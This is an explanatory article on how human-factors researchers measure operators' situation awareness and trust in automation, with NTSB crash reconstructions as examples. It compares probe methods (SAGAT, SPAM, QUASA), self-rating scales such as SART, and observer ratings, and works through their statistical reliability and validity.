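# Measuring operators' situation awareness and trust in autonomous systems with questionnaires and physiological signals

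## What are situation awareness and trust, and why measure them in people who supervise machines?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Trust in automation is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something if the machine fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, measure both in operators, the people who supervise an autonomous system and can intervene in it. An operator may be a driver whose car steers itself, a soldier watching several drones, a technician in a control room or an office worker checking what a software agent has done. The machine does most of the work, and the operator is there to catch its errors. Whether they can catch them depends a good deal on their situation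 awareness and how much they trust the machine.

### A crash in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for spotting hazards. Neither the car nor the driver braked or swerved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The road was straight and lit, and the line of sight to the Honda was clear for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver, some seconds ahead of the Ford, had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

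A camera on the steering column recorded where the Ford driver was looking. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, between looks at the navigation screen that lasted 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. Those glances were too short for him to recognize a stationary car. The monitoring software still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset its five-second distraction timer. The driver also told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but when he described the Honda to the police, he said, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

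The driver did not know what was in front of him, and the NTSB judged that he relied too heavily on the car. The evidence that he didn't know is much stronger, because it follows fairly directly from where he was looking and from the absence of any reaction. That he trusted the car too much is an inference from his long looks away, from two alerts to watch the road (29 and 8 seconds before impact) and from his familiarity with the system. Nobody measured his trust, and he declined an interview. A driver looking for a charging station may also stare at a map without having any settled opinion of his car.

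The difference matters because a driver who fails to see a hazard may need a better warning, while a driver who trusts too much needs to learn what the machine cannot do. At speeds above 65 mph, for instance, the Ford's cruise control by design did not slow for stationary vehicles, a limit the owner's manual did not specifically mention.

### Situation awareness

The most widely used account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In the model that Endsley set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), awareness has three levels. For an operator watching several drones, a question at each level might run as follows:

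- Level 1, perceiving the relevant elements: which drone has the least battery charge left?
- Level 2, understanding what they mean: which drones have too little charge to finish their search and fly home?
- Level 3, projecting what will happen next: if nobody intervenes, which two drones will cross paths in the next two minutes?

An operator can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. The San Antonio driver's phrase "black thing" suggests that he perceived something but did not understand that it was a stopped car. That judgment is hard at night because the main cue is how an object grows in the visual field as it approaches.

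Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, a guide for people who test military systems, stress that situation awareness means knowing what is critical to the task, not everything there is to know. Endsley names attention and working memory as the main limits on it. Experience eases both limits because experts pick out the few items that matter, but it also creates expectations that can mislead them. For example, an air traffic controller who expects a certain type of aircraft may miss that the one on the screen is a different type. Because the controller does not notice the lapse, methods that ask people how aware they are may miss it too.

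### Trust, dependence and calibration

The definition of trust given at the start comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It has two conditions, uncertainty and vulnerability. If nothing can go wrong, or nothing is at stake, an operator doesn't need trust and an experimenter has none to measure. Experimenters therefore create stakes. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) had 30 drivers in a simulator compete for cash while they searched for letters on a touchscreen and the car drove itself. Drivers earned one point for each completed search. They lost 15 points for coming within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or last-moment automatic braking. Risking a bonus may not produce the same attitude as risking one's life.

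In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three forms. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which comes from temperament and culture. Situational trust varies with circumstances, such as the danger of the task or how busy the operator is. Learned trust comes from what the operator has experienced of a particular system or heard about it beforehand. The 2021 review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a rapid shift from trust based on disposition to trust based on experience with the machine. A questionnaire that operators fill in before their first session therefore measures something different from the same questionnaire an hour later.

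Trust is an attitude, distinct from how people behave with a machine. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often circumstances do not allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because both hands are full. The relationship between trust and behavior therefore has to be measured, and its strength varies.

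Lee and See use the word "reliance" for all such behavior, but alarm researchers use it more narrowly, so "dependence" is the safer general term for using an automated system or acting on what it reports. Dependence divides into compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is not acting when it gives none. A drone operator complies by checking the engine whenever a warning light comes on, and relies by leaving the engine gauges alone as long as the light stays dark. An operator can do one without the other. After a run of false alarms, for example, an operator may ignore the light when it is on but still leave the gauges alone when it is off.

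The right level of trust depends on the machine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real performance, and the term also applies to people's confidence in their own performance. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance justifies, and it can lead to misuse. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) blamed the accident partly on overreliance on the automated bridge system. Distrust is less trust than the system's performance justifies, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

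A single trust score at the end of a shift cannot show whether an operator's trust followed changes in what the machine could do, even if the average level looks right. Suppose a drone's image classifier is correct 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% in rain. An operator who trusts it equally in both has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large changes in the machine's capability produce little or no change in trust.

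Workload, the share of a person's mental resources that a task takes up, affects awareness, trust and behavior, so researchers usually measure it too. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, either unweighted or weighted by how often the person picks each item as the more important in fifteen paired comparisons.

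### Why supervising weakens awareness

The NTSB, drawing on decades of research in several industries, regards people as poorly suited to monitoring automation. An operator who only monitors has long stretches with nothing to do. The operator's mind may wander unintentionally, or the operator may choose to do something else, like the driver in an earlier crash at Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone while his car steered. Comprehension can suffer even when operators keep monitoring. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators had lower level 2 awareness under full automation than under partial automation or none.

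Faults are also harder to notice when they are rare. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and viewers could detect a sudden one from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers of brief clips missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. Improving a machine makes its failures rarer, which puts its supervisor in conditions closer to those of the second study.

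Trust matters because people adjust how much they check a machine according to how much they trust it. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), an article on automation on ships' bridges, cites findings from accident research that operators come to see reliable systems as trustworthy and tend to depend on warning systems instead of manual checks. Some of this is sensible, since checking takes time. It becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the machine's real failure rate warrants. Complacency also tends to persist, because an operator who has stopped looking does not see the small errors that would have lowered their trust.

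High trust, then, can lower awareness by reducing monitoring. Awareness can also affect trust. Petersen and colleagues gave drivers either no information about stopped vehicles on the road, a spoken status update, or an update with a suggested action. More information raised trust and helped the drivers with their touchscreen task. The researchers interpreted less watching of the road as a sign of trust, and in their design it was a benefit because it freed the driver for other work. The NTSB treats the same behavior as a cause of death. These views are compatible because whether looking away is a mistake depends on whether the machine can cope alone, which a record of the driver's gaze doesn't show.

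A person's level of trust does not determine their level of situation awareness, or vice versa. A novice may have lost track of every drone and be deeply suspicious of them all, while an expert may know exactly what each one is doing and correctly trust them. Evaluators who measure only trust or only awareness cannot distinguish these people from others who would need quite different help.

### What a measure has to show

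*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes trust as a latent variable, meaning that researchers must infer it from something they can observe. The same is true of situation awareness. These inferences can go wrong in several ways, and there is a separate test for each.

A measure needs reliability, meaning consistency across its items, repetitions or raters. An operator who fills in a trust questionnaire twice in an afternoon, without using the machine in between, should score about the same both times. (For a machine, reliability means the share of cases it gets right.) A measure also needs sensitivity, the ability to tell high levels from low. If the evaluators switch off half of an operator's displays, the operator's awareness score should fall.

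Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. A measure can be consistent without being valid. After a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the NTSB asked a test driver to look at a phone held just above the steering wheel. Ford's monitor consistently misclassified the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield.

Researchers look for three kinds of evidence of validity:

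- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Two awareness tests should put the same ten operators in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity is independence from measures of other things. An awareness score that merely rises and falls with NASA-TLX is probably a workload score.
- Predictive validity is the power to forecast what matters in practice. Operators who score high on awareness should later catch more seeded faults, which are errors that evaluators place in the machine's behavior to see whether anyone notices.

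None of these tests offers a fixed reference like the boiling point of water, which can be used to check a thermometer. Researchers check a new awareness measure against older ones and against task performance, both imperfect standards. Green and colleagues warn against inferring awareness from performance, because good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not ensure it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Even a sound measure should therefore be expected to correlate only modestly with performance, as a mediocre one would. When two measures disagree, researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone which is faulty, and some dispute whether the underlying concepts are sound enough for the question to have an answer.

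### The families of measures

The methods fall into five groups, which differ in what they record and in how many inferences it takes to get from the record to the operator's state of mind.

| Family | Used for awareness | Used for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Questions about the current situation that have a correct answer | No direct equivalent, since a question about trust has no correct answer |
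| Self-ratings | Scales such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Questionnaires such as the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) |
| Observer ratings | An expert scores how the operator scans, asks and reports | An expert judges how readily the operator hands work to the machine |
| Behavior | Time taken to notice and correct a fault | Whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the machine |
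| Physiological signals | Gaze, brain activity | Gaze, heart rhythm, skin conductance |

Self-ratings are cheap, and the same scale can be used in a cockpit and a control room, which makes results easy to compare. However, operators usually complete them from memory after the task, and they can't report lapses they are unaware of. An observer can take notes during the task but sees only behavior and has to guess what the operator understands. Behavior ultimately matters most for safety, though the same action can have many causes, as the San Antonio driver's long looks at his screen illustrate. Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone, but they need the most interpretation. A camera can establish that an operator's eyes pointed at the road for 0.2 seconds, but what the operator took in during that time has to be inferred.

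According to Green and colleagues, measures written for a particular role, system and mission are generally better than all-purpose ones but take considerably more work to prepare. The clearest example is probes, which require someone to establish beforehand what a drone operator needs to know and to record the true state of every drone when each question is asked. Evaluators can then compare what the operator believes with the facts, which they can't do with a rating scale.

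## How do questions asked during a task test what an operator knows?

An evaluator can ask questions to find out whether a drone operator has noticed a low battery, but it is hard to choose when to ask and what the operator may look at while answering. If the displays stay on, the operator can look up the answer, and if the evaluator waits until the end of the session, the operator may have forgotten it. There are two main probe methods. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), evaluators stop the simulation and blank the displays before asking. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask while the task runs and the displays stay visible, and they record how long the operator takes to answer.

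### Preparing and running SAGAT

Endsley introduced SAGAT in 1988. To prepare for it, evaluators first do a goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experienced operators and break the job down into goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. For example, one goal of a drone operator is to bring every drone home, which involves deciding whether to recall any now. To decide, the operator needs to know how much charge each drone has (level 1), whether that is enough for the flight back (level 2) and when it will stop being enough (level 3). Each of these can become a probe.

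The analysis determines what counts as awareness, and it depends on expert judgment. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) describe the instructions for this analysis as largely conceptual and ambiguous. They want researchers always to publish their probes so that others can judge them. More fundamentally, Charles Billings argued in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's (1995) *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* that situation awareness can't be measured because it is an abstraction. He accepted, however, that researchers can evaluate what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation. A SAGAT score measures only that knowledge, so an operator can score 100% and still be unaware of something the evaluators didn't think to ask about.

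The evaluators freeze the simulation, hide every display and ask the operator a batch of questions, called probes, about the situation as it was just before the freeze. They then restart the simulation where it stopped. Moens and colleagues recommend three to five practice runs, no freeze in the first three minutes, and then at least two or three freezes at random times, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should contain about 10 to 15 probes and last no more than two minutes. The timing has to be random because an operator who expected a freeze would check the displays beforehand, and the score would reflect that preparation instead of normal monitoring.

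Researchers often don't follow these rules strictly. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones as they inspected buildings. They froze each seven-minute session three times, although the recommended spacing would put a third freeze at nine minutes or later. They also chose the moments in advance to catch normal flight, a GPS failure, and a GPS failure while drones were returning to land. Random freezes might have missed the failures. But each pilot answered the same six probes at nine freezes, after three practice freezes, and could have learned what to check.

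Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, reduced that risk by writing mostly new probes for each freeze and having each person do the task only once. Their 30 participants worked with a robot dog in a mock search-and-rescue task, guided either by an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real room, or by a phone showing the same information. They still tied each of the three freezes to an event, such as a remote-control car crossing the participant's path.

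### Scoring the answers

Evaluators take the correct answers from the simulator's log at the moment of the freeze. They mark most answers right or wrong, and for quantities such as altitude they usually accept any answer close enough that the error would make no practical difference.

Some probes require a list as the answer, such as which buildings currently have drones working on them. Xu and colleagues scored these by set overlap, dividing the number of items in both the correct list and the pilot's list by the number in at least one of them. If drones are working on buildings A, B and C, and the pilot names B, C and D, two buildings appear in both lists and four appear in at least one, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Naming only B and C would score 2/3, and naming all five buildings on the site would score 3/5. The method therefore penalizes both omissions and false additions, but still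 gives substantial credit for naming every building.

Projection probes are harder to mark because the log at the freeze does not show what happens next, and the operator may change what happens after the restart. Evaluators can run a copy of the simulation forward without the operator and mark the answers against the result. Xu and colleagues instead judged whether the pilot's forecast was consistent with the reason the pilot gave for it, so a well-argued but wrong forecast could earn full marks.

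Evaluators then analyze each level separately. In the drone study, the average score on probes about the mission fell only from 0.76 with 5 drones to 0.70 with 15, but perception rose from 0.65 to 0.80 while comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in perception to their display. Guessing may also have contributed, because "all of them" is a good guess about which buildings are active when 15 drones are spread over five buildings. The study had only six pilots, too few to determine why perception rose.

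In the robot study, Qu and colleagues found that headset users were more aware of the robot than phone users at only one level. When asked where the robot was, 13 of the 15 headset users answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. The headset users were no better at understanding what the robot's movements meant or predicting where it would go next, and they were no more aware of their surroundings at any level. From a total score alone, the researchers might have concluded that the headset improved awareness generally or not at all.

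The remedy for a wrong answer depends on why the operator got it wrong. In his commentary, Billings used a distinction between ideal awareness, a perfect match with the situation; attainable awareness, the best anyone could achieve with the information available; and the operator's actual awareness. If the display never showed a drone's charge, the operator could not have known it, and the designers need to add it. If the display did show it, the operator may need training or a clearer layout. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to log what the displays showed as well as what the drones were doing.

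### What one person's score is worth

Suppose an operator answers 18 yes/no probes over three freezes, six at each freeze, and gets 14 right. The raw score is 14/18, or 78%. Someone who knew nothing would get about half the answers right, so the raw score overstates what the operator knew. The usual correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score) = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

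On this assumption, the operator knew the answers to about 56% of the probes. The correction is smaller when each probe has more options. With four options, the chance score is 25%, and the same 14 right answers would give a corrected score of 70%.

Eighteen probes are also a small sample of everything the evaluators might have asked. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in a score, is

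√(0.78 × 0.22 / 18) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. Correcting for guessing doubles it to about 20 points. A 95% confidence interval for the raw score runs from roughly 55% to 91%, which corresponds to corrected scores from 10% to 82%. The result is therefore compatible with an operator who knew most of the answers and with one who knew very few.

Breaking the score down by level makes the samples smaller still. The 14 right answers might fall like this:

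| Level | Right answers | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2, comprehension | 5 of 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 3, projection | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0% |

The gap between this operator's scores for perceiving the situation and predicting what happens next could be due to chance. Among operators with a true accuracy of 78% at all three levels, about a third would get three or fewer questions right on at least one level.

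A single freeze is even weaker evidence. With six probes, the standard error of the raw score is about 17 points. An operator whose true accuracy is 78% would get four or fewer right at about 40% of freezes, while an operator who guessed every time would get five or six right at 11% of them. These figures understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the answers were independent. An operator who was looking at the wrong drone may get three probes wrong for that one reason, and the freeze may have come at an unusually busy or quiet moment.

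Group averages are much steadier than individual scores. With 30 operators using each of two displays, the sampling error of each average falls below 2 points, although differences between the operators add to it. Probes are therefore better for comparing displays or training programs than for certifying that a particular person is aware.

### Asking without stopping: SPAM and QUASA

The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed SPAM in the 1990s, reasoning that competent operators do not memorize everything. An air traffic controller who knows where to find an aircraft's altitude may not need to remember it, and blanking the display takes away something the controller normally relies on.

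A SPAM probe has two stages. In one air traffic control simulation, participants first heard the word "Ready" over headphones and pressed the space bar when they could spare the attention. They then heard a question and answered it aloud while the traffic kept moving on the screen. The evaluators asked six questions in each 20-minute session. They counted the correct answers and measured response times for those only. They timed from the end of the question to the start of the reply, so that the question's length did not add to the response time. Researchers treat the wait before the key press separately, as a sign of workload.

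A quick correct answer means that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to find it, while a slow one suggests a search. SPAM cannot establish whether the operator knew the fact before hearing the question, because an operator who has not looked at the batteries for ten minutes can glance at the right panel and answer in two seconds. The question may also correct the lapse it was meant to detect. The San Antonio driver, who was looking at a map, might well have looked up if someone had asked him what was ahead. This is a serious limitation for studying people whose main job is to notice things without prompting.

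The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA) adds a confidence rating to each probe. If the operator in the example above was 90% sure on average and got 78% of the answers right, they were overconfident by 12 percentage points. The rating is useful because an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to check the display, unlike one who realizes that their picture of the situation is out of date.

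### How well the methods work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of SAGAT and SPAM, covering 243 studies. Endsley counted how often each method detected a difference the researchers expected, such as one between experts and novices or between two levels of automation. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants, and separate analysis of each level or probe. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64% of studies and QUASA in four out of six. Both SAGAT and SPAM scores predicted performance. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 found such harm from SAGAT.

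Endsley was evaluating her own method. This is less of a concern because many other researchers ran the underlying studies, but she decided how to count their results. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found a serious flaw in how she did this. When Endsley assessed whether awareness predicted performance, she gave a paper full credit if it contained at least one statistically significant positive correlation, however many others were not significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people is significant 41% of the time, but a paper with three tests has a 79% chance of at least one significant result.

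Endsley also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, and got a mean of 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers and got 0.29. Squaring these correlations shows that awareness is associated with about 21% of the variation in performance by Endsley's figure and 8% by theirs. They estimated that the true correlation in a given setting could plausibly lie between −0.19 and 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers together omitted 139 other results or mentioned them only as not significant.

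SAGAT's advantage as a predictor looks doubtful after this correction. Endsley's average correlations were 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, but the filtering had inflated SAGAT's average more than SPAM's. A wider analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers found a roughly medium average correlation for each of ten awareness measures.

The 94% figure for sensitivity calls for caution for the same reason. Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate it, but they note that Endsley again counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result. A study that analyzes ten probes separately has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good displays. The studies that used SAGAT as intended were the ones that analyzed levels or probes separately, so some of their success may come from having more chances to find a significant result.

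The evidence on disruption is more favorable to SAGAT, though the numbers are small. None of 11 SAGAT studies found disruption, compared with six of 15 for the other method. If the two methods were equally disruptive, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But finding no disruption in 11 studies is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one study in four, and studies with two dozen participants can easily miss a moderate effect.

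An independent comparison provides stronger support for SPAM. In the air traffic control simulation described above, 21 people new to the task took part in sessions with each method. After allowing for workload, SPAM response times accounted for 37% of the variation in how often participants let aircraft violate the airspace rules, compared with 12% for SAGAT scores. That difference was not statistically significant, but only SPAM predicted collisions. Participants also performed worse while answering SPAM probes, leaving arriving aircraft waiting for a total of 3,545 seconds on average, compared with 2,491 in the SAGAT sessions. The comparison was not quite fair to either method, because the evaluators asked all 15 SAGAT probes at the end of the session. This avoided interrupting participants but meant that SAGAT sampled only one moment.

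Endsley further objects that SPAM lets operators postpone a question until things calm down, so the probes tend to sample their quieter moments. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so it is harder to tell whether a slow answer reflects poor awareness or a busy operator.

Moens and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2025, screened 2,254 articles and kept 14 systematic reviews, which cover at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. They conclude that SAGAT may be the best current practice, provided that evaluators follow the protocol and the task allows interruptions, and that other tools suit other purposes. They acknowledge that their evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, so their conclusion is not independent of hers. They also point out that researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or the three-level model behind it, which favors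 SAGAT. For example, most studies find little or no correlation between probe scores and operators' own ratings, and reviewers usually count this against the ratings.

There is little evidence on reliability. One of the 14 reviews looked at five SAGAT studies and found information on reliability in only two, all of it low in quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to different items correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SPAM or for the variants of SAGAT. A low alpha is less of a problem for probes than for a questionnaire, since an operator may track batteries closely and neglect flight paths. But it does mean that a different set of probes might have ranked the same operators differently.

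### Memory, cueing and live operations

Critics have called SAGAT a memory test because it removes the displays. Endsley replies that the studies in her review show no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This counters the suspicion that people with good memories score well however little they understand, but not Durso's point that operators may reasonably rely on the screen for some facts instead of remembering them. A control room technician can look up a tank's exact pressure in a second and doesn't need to remember it, but does need to know that the pressure is rising, because otherwise there would be no reason to look. Evaluators can largely meet this objection by asking about meanings and trends instead of exact readings.

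Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that stopping a task to ask about it may change the awareness evaluators want to measure. A question can prompt an operator to recall something they would not otherwise have thought about, and it hints at what to watch from then on. For example, during the second freeze in the robot study, Qu and colleagues asked participants whether there was an obstacle at head height in front of them, and then whether they would need to duck. Anyone who had missed the obstacle could infer from the follow-up question that it was there.

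Defenders of SAGAT cite the 11 studies in which it did not harm performance or workload. Those studies only partly address the concern that the questions change awareness, because an operator who starts checking the batteries after being asked about them may perform just as well as before, or better. Moens and colleagues consider it unresolved whether freezes alter awareness. Evaluators can limit the problem by using a wide range of probes, and they can look for it by comparing scores at the first freeze with scores at later ones. If operators improve steadily on topics that have already come up, they are probably learning from the questions what to watch.

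Researchers can't freeze a car on a highway or an aircraft in flight to ask the operator questions, but they can sometimes stop a small physical task. Qu and colleagues paused the robot, told the participant to stand still and whited out the headset. In most live operations, researchers can only use probes that leave the task running. A colleague can ask these over the radio as if in ordinary conversation, but they still take attention from the work, and without a simulator's log, researchers have to reconstruct the correct answers from other records. *Situation awareness measurement* (Salmon et al.) reviewed the existing methods for use in military command and control and found none yet that was valid and reliable for that setting. Other researchers hope to predict probe scores from eye movements and other signals, which would remove the need to ask questions.

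For now, evaluators usually question operators during tasks in a simulator and must argue separately that people monitor a real system the same way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their pilots may have felt less sense of danger than they would with real drones. One pilot said they would be comfortable with five drones in the real world but would try 15 only in a simulator.

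## What do operators' own ratings of their awareness measure?

When evaluators can't stop a task to ask probe questions, they can ask operators afterwards how aware they were. The most widely used self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990 for use with pilots. SART scores mostly don't match what operators know when tested with probes, and they depend heavily on how hard the task felt and how confident the operator was.

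### How SART turns ten ratings into a score

After a task, the operator rates ten items from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The items fall into three groups:

- Demand on attention (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply of attention (S): how alert the operator was, how much they concentrated, how widely they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
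- Understanding (U): how much information the operator gained, how good it was and how familiar the situation was.

Evaluators add up the ratings in each group and calculate:

SART score = U − (D − S)

Suppose a drone operator's ratings on a calm morning are D = 9, S = 20 and U = 15, which gives a score of 15 − (9 − 20) = 26. In the afternoon the wind picks up. The operator understands the situation just as well but finds it much less stable and more complex, so D rises to 18 and the score falls to 15 − (18 − 20) = 17. The score would also have fallen to 17 if the weather had stayed calm and the operator's rating of their understanding had dropped from 15 to 6. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the situation became more demanding or the operator understood it less.

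Taylor subtracted demand because he thought awareness depends on having enough attention for what the situation requires. This is a reasonable account of what affects awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But a SART score tends to fall as demand rises whether or not operators lose track of anything, so it can't be used to tell whether they have. Possible scores run from −14 to 46, and the understanding items account for only 18 of those 60 points.

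The wording of the items is also a problem. On one printed form, *Situational Awareness Rating Technique*, the items on concentration and on division of attention have the same explanation, in which a high rating means concentrating on many aspects of the situation and a low one means focusing on only one. An operator who rightly ignores nine healthy drones to save a tenth would score low on both. The item on information quantity covers how much the operator has received and understood, so an operator who has misread the battery display can sincerely give a high rating of 7.

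The overlap with workload also shows up in data. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a factor analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding which items rise and fall together. SART's demand and supply ratings grouped with the NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, while understanding formed a separate group. If evaluators give operators both questionnaires and the scores are related, the reason may be only that both ask about the same thing.

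### Comparing ratings with probe scores

In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), Endsley brought together studies that had used both self-ratings and probes. According to the summary in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, though a few found moderate correlations.

Counting significant results is a crude way to judge whether the ratings and probes are related, and many of these studies were small. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 20 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time, so repeated null results do not establish that the two are unrelated. They are evidence against a strong relationship, however, because about four in five such studies would detect a true correlation of 0.6.

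Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect people's confidence in their awareness, along with their workload. The most direct evidence comes from a single study that used QUASA, the probe method with confidence ratings. People with higher SART scores were more confident but got fewer answers right. If SART measured knowledge, they should have got more right.

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure independently of Endsley in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. Twenty students played a military commander who receives reports from the field and marks buildings, routes and threats on a map. They answered 24 SAGAT-style probes during freezes and completed SART at the end. Probe scores correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy of the finished map. SART scores did not correlate significantly with either map accuracy or probe scores.

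This result makes the probes look somewhat better than they are, because many of them were about the locations of buildings, fires and enemy forces, which is close to what the students had to put on the map. The correlation is also imprecise. With 20 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.85. But one difference between the measures does not depend on these numbers. As Salmon and colleagues point out, SART does not refer to anything specific in the task. A student could complete it without remembering where any building was.

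Some evidence supports SART. In the air traffic control simulation that compared SAGAT with SPAM, the 21 participants also filled in SART after one of their sessions. After allowing for workload, SART accounted for 20% of the variation in procedural errors, such as sending an aircraft out of the airspace at the wrong altitude. SAGAT accounted for 19%, and SPAM response times did not predict these errors.

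People filled in SART after they had seen how the session went, which is one reason to doubt that it was detecting awareness here. Suppose two drone operators both fail to notice a low battery. One drone happens to land with seconds of charge left, and the other crashes. The operators were equally unaware, but the one whose drone crashed will probably give lower ratings. Knowing the outcome can therefore create a correlation between ratings and performance even if awareness played no part. Evaluators can reduce this bias by collecting ratings before they reveal any results, but an operator who watched the drone crash will already know the outcome.

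### Why an operator's belief is still worth knowing

Even if self-ratings mainly measure confidence, confidence affects safety. Operators who wrongly feel they know what is happening, as the San Antonio driver apparently did, may not look again. Someone reviewing an AI agent's code may likewise stop looking for faults once they feel sure there are none. *Measuring Situation Awareness* argues for keeping self-ratings because people need an accurate sense of their own awareness to monitor well and to respond when automation fails.

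For this purpose, however, SART is a poor choice. Evaluators need to know whether an operator's confidence is justified. They can compare QUASA's confidence ratings with the percentage of correct answers, but they can't do the same with a SART score of 26. The timing of the rating also matters, because whether an operator checks the batteries depends on how confident they feel at that moment, not on how they remember feeling an hour later.

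Other self-rating scales follow Endsley's three levels more closely. On the Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS), as Salmon et al. describe it, people rate how easily they could identify the important elements of the situation, understand them and project what would happen next, and how well they identified their goals. Four separate questions cover the mental effort this took. Answers range from 1 (ideal) to 4 (worst). The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) is a version of CARS for military field exercises. Rating effort separately avoids SART's problem of mixing workload into the score, but Endsley's review still found that these scales agreed inconsistently with probes.

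### Ratings by trained observers

An observer may notice lapses that the operator misses. With the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating System (SABARS), experts watch an infantry platoon leader during a field exercise and rate 28 behaviors from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or mark them not applicable. The designers chose these behaviors for platoon leaders, so evaluators would need a new list for drone operators. In one study of 14 people, SABARS ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

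Most other observer scales come from medicine, where raters score awareness alongside other nontechnical skills such as communication and teamwork. They tend to agree least on awareness. In the studies summarized in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, raters of surgeons agreed well on some skills but poorly on awareness, and raters of anesthetists also agreed least on awareness. At least one other scale achieved high agreement, so the problem may be partly solvable. But observers still have to guess what a surgeon has understood, because they can't hear it the way they hear communication.

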